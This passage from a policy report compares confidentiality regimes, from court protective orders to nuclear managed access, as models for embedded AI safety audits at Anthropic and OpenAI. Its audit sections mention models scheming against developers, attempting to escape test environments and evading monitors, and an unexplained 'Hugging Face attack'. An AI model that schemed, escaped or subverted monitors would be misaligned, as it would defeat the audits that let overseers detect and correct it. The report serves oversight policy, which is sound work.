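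Two months later, in March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), called for a protocol to remove personal details from these logs too. The two sets total 108 million logs, not far short of the number the newspapers first requested. Discovery was still under way in late May, when Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over testimony from its trial against Elon Musk (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026).

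A rival would have gained little from the answers in the first sample, because OpenAI's former customers had already seen them all and the models that wrote them were at least a year old when Wang ruled. Removing names protects users but not a developer's methods, so the rulings are weaker evidence about how a court would treat recent training logs. Twenty million logs is 25 times the number of samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. If that many logs contained the full reasoning of an unreleased model, the developer would have a much better case for letting reviewers search them only on its own machines.

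### Breaches and punishments

The best-known breach in a technology case happened through carelessness. In *Apple v. Samsung*, Apple had disclosed the terms of its patent licence with Nokia for outside lawyers only. In 2012 Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, sent Samsung an expert's report that still contained some of these terms, and more than 50 Samsung employees gained access to them. The mistake came to light after a Samsung executive told Nokia in a 2013 negotiation that he knew the terms, according to Nokia. A magistrate judge found insufficient evidence of anything worse than bad judgement. He ordered Quinn Emanuel to pay Apple's and Nokia's legal costs for the dispute, about $2 million.

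David Egilman, a doctor working as an expert for patients' lawyers, deliberately broke a protective order in litigation over Zyprexa, Eli Lilly's antipsychotic drug. He believed the company's documents showed it had hidden the drug's risks. In December 2006, before Eli Lilly could object, he sent them to a lawyer in Alaska who had subpoenaed them for a different case. The lawyer passed them to *The New York Times*, which published stories about them. A federal judge ordered the recipients to return the documents, and Egilman later paid Eli Lilly $100,000. The model order tries to prevent this by requiring anyone who receives such a subpoena to tell the owner promptly and, if the owner objects in time, to wait for a ruling.

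A vague order is hard to enforce. In 2022 an appeals court overturned a contempt finding against Leader Accessories, which Static Media had sued over a stadium seat patent. Leader's lawyer had shared Static Media's confidential documents with a lawyer for another company accused of infringing the same patent. The order allowed the documents to be used only for the lawsuit, but the appeals judges thought there was fair doubt about whether that included a joint defence. Auditors might similarly be unsure whether they can use one audit's findings to plan the next, so the agreement should specify this.

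These cases became known through a remark in a negotiation, a newspaper article and an exchange between opposing lawyers. As with misuse by auditors, the small number of known breaches is weak evidence of how often breaches happen.

### What an audit agreement has to replace

A developer and an auditor can copy most of a protective order into a contract, but they can't give themselves a judge with the power to compel disclosure. When OpenAI resisted handing over the logs, Wang could order it to do so and require it to comply while it appealed. Even so, nearly six months passed between the newspapers' July request and Stein's ruling, which is too long for an auditor who has 20 business days.

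The nearest substitute is a neutral person whom both sides choose before the audit, with the technical knowledge to settle a dispute within a day or two. The contract could require the developer to justify each refusal, as the model order does, and to give the disputed records to the neutral person at once. That would stop a developer from winning by delaying. In *U.S. Steel*, the dissenting judge, Philip Nichols, suggested a similar role for an expert acceptable to both sides, who could read the secret documents and tell the court what they showed without revealing the secrets.

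Contempt is harder to replace, because a judge can fine or jail someone who disobeys an order, whereas a person who breaks a contract usually just owes money. The two sides can agree in advance how much would be owed, and that the developer may ask a court for an urgent injunction. If the court grants it, any further breach is contempt. Each member of the audit team could also sign personally, as experts do in court, so that anyone who moves to a rival remains bound. Unlike lawyers, AI auditors can't lose a licence for misconduct, but a reputation for leaking would probably end their access to other developers.

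The auditor also needs protection against the developer. A developer that breaks its promise of access may owe damages, but the auditor would struggle to prove what an unfinished audit was worth. Giving the auditor the right to report that the developer refused access to a record would often deter the developer more than the threat of a lawsuit.

The Northern District of California excludes from its definition of an expert anyone who has ever worked for either side or for a competitor of either side, and AI audits should not adopt this rule unchanged. In a patent case, the lawyers can usually find a professor or a consultant who qualifies. But many of the people who know how to audit a frontier model learned to do it at a frontier developer. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. A developer that insisted on the court's definition would exclude her, along with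 many of the auditors most likely to notice that something was missing. The developer could get much of the same protection by asking where each person works now, what they advise on, and what they have agreed not to do next.

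## How do regulators stop disclosed records from helping competitors?

A regulator usually has to write one rule for everyone who might ask for the records, whereas a judge can question each expert's background and settle each objection in turn. The EU's Data Act and the European Medicines Agency restrict what readers may do with the records. US pesticide law and US defence rules mainly restrict who may read them, and nuclear safeguards restrict how much an inspector sees.

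### Data from connected products

The EU's Data Act gives people who own, rent or lease a connected product a right to the data it generates. A connected product is a device, such as a modern tractor, that records and can transmit data about its use or surroundings. These users can have the data sent to a third party, such as an independent repairer. The Act has applied since September 12, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act*.

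A rival could buy a tractor, request its data and use the data to design a competing one. Article 4(10) of the EU Data Act forbids users to develop a competing connected product with the data, or to share the data for that purpose. Article 6(2)(e) applies the same ban to third parties who receive the data. Both articles also forbid using the data to work out the manufacturer's finances, assets or production methods.

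Two products compete if EU competition law places them in the same market, which depends on whether customers would accept one in place of the other. A company may not use a tractor's data to build a rival tractor, but recital 39 lets it build a new kind of device that doesn't compete with tractors. It may also offer a competing service, and recital 30 expressly allows a repair business that takes customers from the manufacturer. Recital 32 accepts some reverse engineering for repairs.

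This line suits a law meant to open up the market for repairs and services, but it would work badly for an AI audit because developers sell most of their models as online services. A contract that copied the Act's wording could leave a rival free to use an auditor's notes to improve its own chatbot. The ban on learning about production methods would be too strict, since an auditor has to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. An audit agreement would have to let auditors learn this while forbidding commercial use of what they learn.

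A manufacturer can't refuse a request just because the data contain a trade secret. Articles 4 and 5 set out what it can do instead:

1. It identifies the secret data and agrees on proportionate protection with the recipient, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict access rules. A third party receives secret data only as far as its agreed purpose strictly requires.
2. If they can't agree, or the recipient breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold the secret data or stop sharing them. It must give its reasons in writing and notify a national authority.
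3. It may refuse outright only in exceptional cases, for specific data, if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage despite the protection. Recital 31 explains this as serious and irreparable loss.
4. The requester can complain to the authority or, if the manufacturer agrees, go to a dispute settlement body, which has 90 days to decide. A manufacturer that loses there pays the fees and the requester's reasonable expenses. A requester that loses owes the manufacturer nothing unless it clearly acted in bad faith.

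The rule on costs discourages weak refusals, and an audit agreement could copy it, with a much shorter deadline.

The European Commission's draft Digital Omnibus of November 19, 2025 would change the Data Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) sets out the changes line by line. The draft would add a second ground for refusing to share data, which is a high risk that trade secrets reach companies from countries with weaker protection, or companies they control. Under the existing text, weak protection abroad is only one piece of evidence a manufacturer can use to show likely damage. The new ground would make part of the Act a limit on who may receive data.

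The Act gives manufacturers little help in detecting misuse. It bars them from keeping more information about a recipient's access than they need to carry out the request and secure their systems. This prevents a manufacturer from spying on a competing repairer, but it also leaves fewer records to consult if a copied product appears. A developer that logs its auditors' searches faces the same conflict.

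If a manufacturer can prove that a third party used the data to develop a competing product, Article 11 requires the third party to erase the data and pay compensation. The third party may also have to stop selling the product and destroy it. The article doesn't list the same offence for users. They face these remedies only if they remove technical protections or fail to keep agreed safeguards, though national law may impose other penalties. It is too early to judge how well the ban works, because a rival that obtained data in late 2025 may still be designing its product.

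### Published clinical reports

A company that wants to sell a medicine throughout the EU often has to submit reports of its clinical trials to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency has published such reports since October 2016, according to its *Clinical data publication*. Outside researchers can use them to check the agency's conclusions. A rival could also file them with a regulator in another country to support its own product, without paying for any trials.

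The European Medicines Agency's policy (2019) has two sets of terms. Anyone who registers may read the reports on screen for non-commercial purposes. To download them, users must provide an EU address and proof of identity, including a passport or identity card number. They may use the downloaded reports only for non-commercial research. Both sets of terms forbid using the reports to support an application to market a medicine anywhere in the world, or making "any unfair commercial use" of them.

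The agency originally planned to let outsiders read the reports only on screen. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical treatments, objected that this would make scientific analysis impossible, according to GaBI Online's *EMA changes transparency plans to increase access to data* (2014). A researcher who wanted to rerun a trial's statistics, for example, would have had to retype its tables. The agency changed its plans and allowed downloads for research. An AI auditor could work without downloads, but only if the auditor could search and analyse the logs, as well as read them, on the developer's own machines.

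The companies decide whether to enforce the terms. A company that submitted a report can sue under Dutch law if a user breaks them, even though it has no contract with that user. The agency accepts no responsibility for users' compliance. It can close the account of a user who breaks the terms, but this does little to penalize someone who already has the files. An article in Applied Clinical Trials argued that these enforceable terms keep the reports from being fully public data.

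The ban on using disclosed reports in marketing applications is easier to enforce because a rival would have to submit the reports to a regulator, which can ask where they came from. The agency also watermarks each report as a reminder that commercial use is forbidden. A rival that only learns from a report which trial design failed doesn't have to submit anything that would reveal this. The agency accepts this because the policy is partly meant to let all developers of medicines learn from past successes and failures.

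AI developers have no equivalent of this filing, and they would not want rivals to learn from their methods. A ban modelled on the agency's terms would protect ideas much less well than documents, such as a set of test questions that a rival published as its own.

The agency also uses redaction and delay. A company may propose to black out confidential passages, but it must justify each one, and the agency decides. Clinical data are generally not considered confidential, but exceptions include measurements that could reveal which other diseases a company hopes to treat. The agency does not publish the records until the decision on the medicine is final, and usually aims to publish them 60 days later, when the company is often already selling the medicine.

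In its first year the agency published 54 dossiers on 50 medicines. It later suspended publication for all but COVID-19 medicines, then resumed it for medicines with new active ingredients that its committee assessed from September 2023 onwards. These numbers show that the public can check records while companies keep their secrets, on a modest scale, but they don't measure how many readers obeyed the terms.

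### Pesticide safety data

Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the United States must submit safety studies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Monsanto told the courts in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that it had spent more than $23.6 million on its studies. Section 10 of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) (U.S. Code, *Protection of trade secrets and other information*) lets the public see what the studies found. It keeps manufacturing processes and some details of ingredients secret unless the EPA finds that people need them to avoid an unreasonable risk.

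Section 10(g) also bars the EPA from knowingly giving a company's information to an employee or agent of any business that makes, sells or distributes pesticides outside the United States, unless the company consents. Congress introduced this rule in 1978 to stop competitors from using the studies to register their own pesticides abroad, according to EPA's *Explanation of the Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status*.

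A rival that sells only in the United States may read the studies. The EPA can control how that rival uses them because it decides on every US registration, and a separate part of the law sets when an applicant may rely on another company's data and what it must pay. The EPA has no such control over an application in Brazil or India. Congress therefore restricted who could read the studies in cases where the agency couldn't observe how they were used. An AI developer has a similar problem with nearly all its rivals, wherever they are, because it can't observe how they would use its records.

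People who request the studies sign EPA's *Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* (2026), which states that they are not a foreign or multinational producer and do not work for one. They also affirm that they aren't seeking the information to deliver or sell it to such a producer, and that they won't deliver it intentionally or through negligence. Anyone acting for a client has to name the client. The statute requires only the promises about delivery, so the statement about the signer's own status goes beyond it. Knowingly lying on the form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

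When the EPA discloses a company's data, it must record who received the data and whom the recipients represent, and must tell the company. It does not track the data after that. The company knows its market better than the agency does, so it might recognise, for example, a consultant who also works for a foreign competitor. But the company usually learns who the recipients are only after the disclosure, so it can investigate a leak but not prevent one.

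The form also imposes no cooling-off period, so a consultant can truthfully sign it in May and join a multinational producer in June. The consultant is still bound by the promise not to deliver the information, but nobody has to tell the EPA about the new job.

The statute makes one exception for safety. In a public proceeding on whether a pesticide causes unreasonable harm, the EPA may disclose relevant information to anyone, subject to the other restrictions in section 10. Congress put the public's need to examine a possible danger ahead of the risk that a foreign rival might benefit.

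### Advisers on defence programmes

The US Department of Defense hires outside firms to help it oversee weapons programmes. These support contractors have to read manufacturers' proprietary technical data, so they are in almost the same position as AI auditors.

The department's contract clause *Rights in Technical Data* (2025) defines which firms qualify. A support contractor's main task must be to give the government independent and impartial advice. It may not be affiliated with the programme's main contractor, that contractor's direct subcontractors, or a direct competitor of any of these firms in the type of product or service the programme is developing. In US procurement rules, two firms are affiliated if one controls the other or a third party controls both.

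This test would probably have denied Tata access to CSC's insurance programs, because Tata sold a competing platform while maintaining them. It would not exclude an AI auditor merely for auditing several developers, since selling an audit to a company doesn't create control. A consultancy that builds AI agents might fail the test for audits of agents but pass it for other audits.

The firms that qualify must also accept limits on use. A second clause, *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2025), lets them use the data only to advise the government on that programme, and forbids them to use the data to compete for any contract, public or private. It also gives the data's owner several rights:

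- The contractor must make sure that the owner learns of the access within 30 days.
- The owner may require the contractor to sign a confidentiality agreement with it directly. This agreement must apply the clause's restrictions and can't add others unless both sides want them.
- The owner can sue the contractor for a breach, even if the two never signed anything with each other.

The restriction on extra terms would be valuable in AI audits because it would keep an owner from delaying or weakening the oversight by demanding ever stricter conditions. The owner would still get a personal promise from the contractor, but couldn't use the negotiation to decide what the government's advisers may examine.

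The contractor accepts these duties before it sees any data, as the department explained in the Federal Register. It must also bind its employees before they see any. But the department does little of the checking afterwards. Its final rule (Federal Register, 2013) dropped a requirement that contractors supply copies of their confidentiality agreements, because the department decided that collecting them was not worth the administrative work. That leaves enforcement mostly to the owner, who may learn of the access a month after it happened and has no right under the clause to inspect what the contractor does with the data.

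The clauses described here date from January and August 2025. The department has since restructured its rules on technical data and put them in plainer language, effective February 1, 2026, according to *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready* (2026).

### Managed access in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Many countries have also signed an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places to look for undeclared nuclear work. The agency usually gives at least 24 hours' notice of these visits, but it can give as little as two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already working.

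IAEA inspection visits can expose industrial secrets. The preamble of Slovenia's protocol, published by the legal database Tax-Fin-Lex, commits the IAEA to take every precaution to protect them and to do no more than it needs to. Article 7 of the model protocol also entitles a country to "managed access", which means it may ask for limits on a visit to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements, or prevent the spread of knowledge that would help someone build nuclear weapons. For example, the country might cover a machine, switch off screens or lead inspectors along an agreed route.

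The country may limit what inspectors see, but the limits may not stop them from doing what they need to do to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A country that covers a machine therefore has to leave the inspectors another way to check.

A dispute in Brazil shows how that can work, although it arose under an older type of safeguards agreement. In 2004 Brazil put panels in front of the centrifuges at its uranium enrichment plant in Resende to protect their design. After months of argument, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors would see more of the surrounding pipes and valves but not the centrifuges. The inspectors could then measure the uranium going in and coming out, and look for pipes that might carry some of it away, without needing to know how the centrifuges worked.

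An AI developer could treat a training recipe in the same way. In the monitoring example, it could black out the scores its training method gave each action and leave the actions visible. The auditor would still see whether an agent tried to leave the test environment. But if the claim were about the scoring method, such as a claim that it never rewarded escape attempts, the same redaction would make the audit impossible.

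Managed access is much weaker if the host can change the site before inspectors arrive. In 2015 the IAEA investigated a building at Parchin, an Iranian military site, under a special arrangement in which Iranians took samples while the agency monitored them. The agency said it could vouch for the samples, but concluded that Iran's extensive work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. Logs are easier to alter than a building, so an auditor with a restricted view needs proof that the records are complete and unchanged.

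Countries can also influence who inspects them by rejecting proposed inspectors, though the IAEA's board can consider the matter if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Iran had the right to do this under its safeguards agreement. An AI developer with an unrestricted veto over individual auditors could similarly weaken an audit without breaking its contract.

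The Chemical Weapons Convention offers one more technique, called random selective access. The host lets inspectors enter only some of the buildings, but the inspectors choose which. If one of 20 buildings contains evidence of a violation and inspectors pick five at random, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. Over four such visits the chance rises to about 68 per cent, if the host can't move the evidence. The host still keeps three-quarters of its buildings closed on each visit.

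### What someone can check

All five regimes rely on honesty to some extent, but for different things.

| Regime | Main limit | What someone can check | What depends on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Use: no competing product | Whether the agreed safeguards are in place, and whether a similar product appears | What the recipient's engineers do with what they learned |
| EMA clinical reports | Use: no support for a marketing application | Who downloaded a report, and whether a later application contains it | Whether a company uses it to plan its own research |
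| FIFRA section 10(g) | Person: no foreign or multinational producers | The signer's employer and named client | Whether the signer has hidden a client or later passes on the data |
| Defence support contractors | Person and use: no competitors, and advice only | Who controls the firm and what it sells | Whether the firm draws on the data in a later bid |
| Nuclear managed access | View: no sight of shielded items | What the inspectors saw, and whether it was enough for a conclusion | Whether they keep quiet about what they did see |

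Of these safeguards, the promise not to pass on pesticide data relies most on the signer's honesty. The EPA can confirm who employs the signer on the day of the request, but it has no routine way to detect a copy passed on a year later. A defence contractor's promise not to use data in a bid is nearly as hard to check, although the department has excluded the firms with the most obvious reason to break it. Under managed access, the host doesn't need a promise about the covered machine, because the inspector never sees it.

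Penalties can make up for weak detection only if they are very large. Suppose a company could save $20 million by copying a rival's studies, and the rival would find out one time in ten. If the company had to repay only the $20 million when caught, it would still gain $18 million on average. The penalty would have to be at least $200 million to remove that gain. An order to destroy the finished product, as under the Data Act, might cost the company that much. A criminal penalty for the person who signs, as under FIFRA, may deter better than a fine that the employer can treat as a business expense.

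It is easier to check a limit before granting access than to prove a breach afterwards. An AI developer can find out within days who owns an auditor and what else that firm sells, and it knows which records it has withheld. But withholding a record can hide a failure as well as a trade secret, so an audit agreement should follow the IAEA's rule and require a developer that withholds a record to give the auditor another way to answer the question.

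## What limits do auditors inside AI companies work under now?

No common standard binds Anthropic and OpenAI, so each auditor inside them works under terms it negotiated. METR has the widest access. At Anthropic, six of its staff can use much the same internal systems as the company's own risk teams. OpenAI has agreed to give four auditors access to smaller sets of records, in one case for only six weeks.

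### From pledges to agreements

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Altman promised outside auditors "employee-like access", and critics have since used that phrase against OpenAI.

Later that month Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Reuters reported that the two companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. On September 22, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI said a developer and an assessor should agree on scope and access before testing starts. Employees, by contrast, can usually follow a lead into another system without negotiating a new agreement.

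At the end of September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and AI executives. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the accord does not specify how to carry it out, and auditors tried to fill that gap. Reuters reported that more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for broad access and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It called for "employee-equivalent access".

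Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as evaluators, and said the company was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report, Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Faculty, though named first, therefore has less access than METR.

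On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how models behave; Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings; and METR. METR now has agreements with two companies that compete directly with each other.

### The terms side by side

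The best-documented agreements are the one between METR and Anthropic and those that Apollo Research and Transluce have with OpenAI. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. For METR, it draws on an earlier UA.News article and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

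| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records opened | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Relevant code and datasets, training results with reasoning and rewards, and queries to checkpoints, all for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from training and testing, and safety case documents |
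| Grounds for withholding | Unclear; the known exceptions concern publication, not access | Technical infeasibility, security risk or protection of intellectual property, but not because a record is unfavourable | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Place and devices | Anthropic's offices and laptops | Inside OpenAI | OpenAI's offices and devices |
| Approval of audit staff | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI reviews and approves each person |
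| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo Research may suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Duration | Since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |

OpenAI's other two agreements are harder to compare. METR may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and within what an OpenAI post, quoted by thezvi, calls "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". OpenAI and METR also plan a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but haven't agreed on its scope. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, and ITPro reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

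Goodfire's role is barely an audit, because its researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs, and someone who helped repair a run is badly placed to judge it afterwards. Accountants call this the self-review threat, and it is why US law forbids auditors to keep the books of the listed companies they audit. Goodfire's staff will also learn how OpenAI fixes a run that goes wrong, which a rival would probably value more than most test results.

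### OpenAI's right to withhold records

OpenAI may withhold records from Apollo Research if sharing them is technically infeasible or a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. The intellectual property exception is by far the broadest, since source code, training data and scoring methods can all be trade secrets. It could cover nearly everything on Apollo Research's list.

The agreement works only if OpenAI sparingly uses its power to withhold records as intellectual property. One of the four claims that Apollo Research will test is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. To test it, Apollo has to see which actions training rewarded, and OpenAI has promised to share the rewards from its training runs. But the scoring method is also among the records a competitor would most like to have. If OpenAI later withheld the rewards as intellectual property,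 Apollo could not check that claim.

Two terms discourage OpenAI from citing intellectual property to hide embarrassing records. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold a record merely because it looks bad, and Apollo Research may explain publicly what limited its work. An unexplained refusal would therefore make OpenAI somewhat less credible. But Apollo Research can't easily show that embarrassment was the real reason for a refusal without seeing the record. A court solves this problem by letting a judge read the disputed document.

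If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access, it first raises the dispute with its contact there, then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which is separate from the managers who refused access but still part of the organisation under audit. Transluce's announcement gives no deadline for a decision, and a two-week dispute would take up a third of the six-week pilot.

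Auditors may receive records late. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days on the Hugging Face investigation. They flagged gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, according to Reuters.

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That list could be one of the most useful results of the pilot, because other auditors could ask for the same records and developers would have to explain any refusal.

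### Are the scopes too narrow?

Critics accept that the four organisations are competent but say OpenAI has given them too little. In a story by the US broadcaster NPR, which Boise State Public Radio republished, Sydney Von Arx said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo Research, its staff must bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI could set very different terms for each assessor. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

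According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly over how they had shared information with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. Another, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Employees who know of these dismissals may be reluctant to tell auditors anything that OpenAI hasn't cleared.

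OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said auditors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm in a formal statement what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

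The critics are right that these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce agrees with them about its own access, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. But a narrow audit can still be useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building an audit around specific safety claims that evidence could prove false, and the pilot follows that design. An auditor with the right records for four claims may learn more than one who can look anywhere in the company for the same four months.

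The more serious weakness is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four audits covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the main job Amodei had in mind. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion, but a monitor can work perfectly while staff ignore its alerts, and the evidence of that would probably be in Slack.

Slack messages are also among the hardest records to share safely with auditors, because a message about an ignored alert may appear next to one about next year's training method, and nobody can separate them in advance. OpenAI could let an auditor search messages from the staff who handle alerts, for the period of one training run, on OpenAI's own machines. That would expose far less than an ordinary employee's account does, and would still show how staff responded to alerts.

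Anthropic's agreement with METR is evidence that a developer can give auditors much more access, though a developer that does so may also restrict more of what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report from inside the company, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

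### Screening, observers and work for rivals

OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before they start. A developer can reasonably refuse someone who advises a competitor on training. But the same power would let it refuse the auditor who found the most faults last time and cite confidentiality as the reason. Transluce could escalate the refusal as a disagreement over conditions. A better rule would require the developer to give a written reason based only on facts about the person's work, clients and finances.

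Reuters reported that the measures under discussion in October included having the developer's employees observe embedded teams. An observer would make it harder to photograph a screen or copy a file, but wouldn't stop an auditor from remembering a training recipe. The observer's presence would also show the developer which problems the auditor suspects, and employees might speak less freely with a colleague in the room. A developer could get much of the same protection from laptops that block copying, as long as the audit team, not the developer's managers, controlled the record of its searches.

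The talks also covered the ban on working inside two developers at once. If the ban is worded to apply to each person, METR can send six people to Anthropic and others to OpenAI, but if it applies to the whole organisation, METR has to give up one of the two companies.

Barring individual staff from examining rival developers is less restrictive than barring their whole audit organisation, but someone who has seen an unusual monitoring method at Anthropic might still mention it to a colleague who is about to examine OpenAI's monitor. To prevent this, the organisation would have to keep separate files and hold separate meetings for each developer, and choose one senior person who may see both sets of information. That is a heavy burden for a small nonprofit, and the organisation would lose the benefit of recognising a weakness it has seen at another developer.

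### Cooling-off periods

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on "conflict disclosures & cool off periods". Neither Transluce's announcement nor the reports by NPR, ITPro and Mother Jones give the length of these periods.

Cooling-off periods come in two kinds. One keeps an auditor away from the developer's rivals for a while, so that what the auditor learned has time to go out of date. The other keeps an auditor from taking a job with the company it has just audited. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, a US accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year. This stops auditors from going easy on a future employer, but it doesn't protect secrets. An agreement should specify which kind it requires, because an AI auditor might leave for a rival or for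 the audited developer.

Keeping auditors away from rivals for six to twelve months would cover much of the time in which a typical secret stays valuable, but finding enough auditors would be difficult. Suppose four developers each want an embedded team of six, the size of the METR and Apollo Research teams, and replace it every four months. That requires 24 auditors at any time. If each auditor must then stay away from rivals for 12 months and doesn't return to the same developer, each is available for only four months in every 16, so the four developers would need 96 qualified people.

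They could reduce the number by keeping the same people at the same developer. But an auditor who spends years in one company's offices tends to become friendly with its staff and used to its habits. Financial regulators require rotation to limit this risk. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must step down after five years. A cooling-off rule instead encourages auditors to stay with one developer, because staying is the easiest way to comply.

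If the bar depended on what each person read, the developers would need fewer people. For example, if only two members of each team studied training methods, and the other four read transcripts and interviewed staff, the bar could apply only to the first two. The developers would then need 48 people instead of 96.

### What California law allows

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all based in California, where a cooling-off period would be hard to enforce. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as the sale of a company.

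The leading case on employees is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm, had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he would not do similar work for clients he had served there. The California Supreme Court held that clause void and refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. The legislature wrote the decision into the statute, effective January 2024. An individual auditor's promise not to join a rival developer for a year would probably be void for the same reason, even if it covered only work on agent monitoring.

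California courts treat restraints between businesses more leniently. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the drug company Forward had agreed, in a settlement with Biogen, to stop developing a compound for neurological diseases. That ended its work with a smaller partner, Ixchel, which sued Biogen, arguing that section 16600 voided the agreement. The California Supreme Court held instead that courts should judge such restraints under a rule of reason, based on whether the agreement helps or harms competition overall.

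A developer has a much better chance of enforcing a limit on what the audit organisation does than on where its staff may work. For example, METR could promise OpenAI that nobody who had read OpenAI's training code would audit a rival's training for six months. METR would keep the promise through how it assigned its staff, and a court would ask whether the restriction was reasonable. A short restriction on a specific subject, tied to what a person had read, should be more likely to pass that test than a general ban on serving competitors.

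Under the 2024 amendment, section 16600 also protects people who are not parties to the contract that restrains them. If OpenAI and METR agreed that METR's staff could not take jobs at Google, the staff could argue that the agreement was in effect an employee non-compete. It is unsettled how a court would treat an embedded AI auditor.

Such an agreement would not stop an auditor from resigning and joining a rival days later. The auditor would still have to keep the company's secrets, but California courts have refused to block a new job merely because the person would inevitably draw on secrets from the old one. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids injunctions that prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows. An audit organisation could offer its staff well-paid work on other subjects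 after an assignment, to give them a reason to stay while the secrets become outdated.

### Auditors with other business

Business ties can give an auditor a reason to go easy on a developer it is close to, or to pass on what it learns if it is close to a rival. Anthropic's published criteria deal mainly with leniency towards the developer. Under them, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

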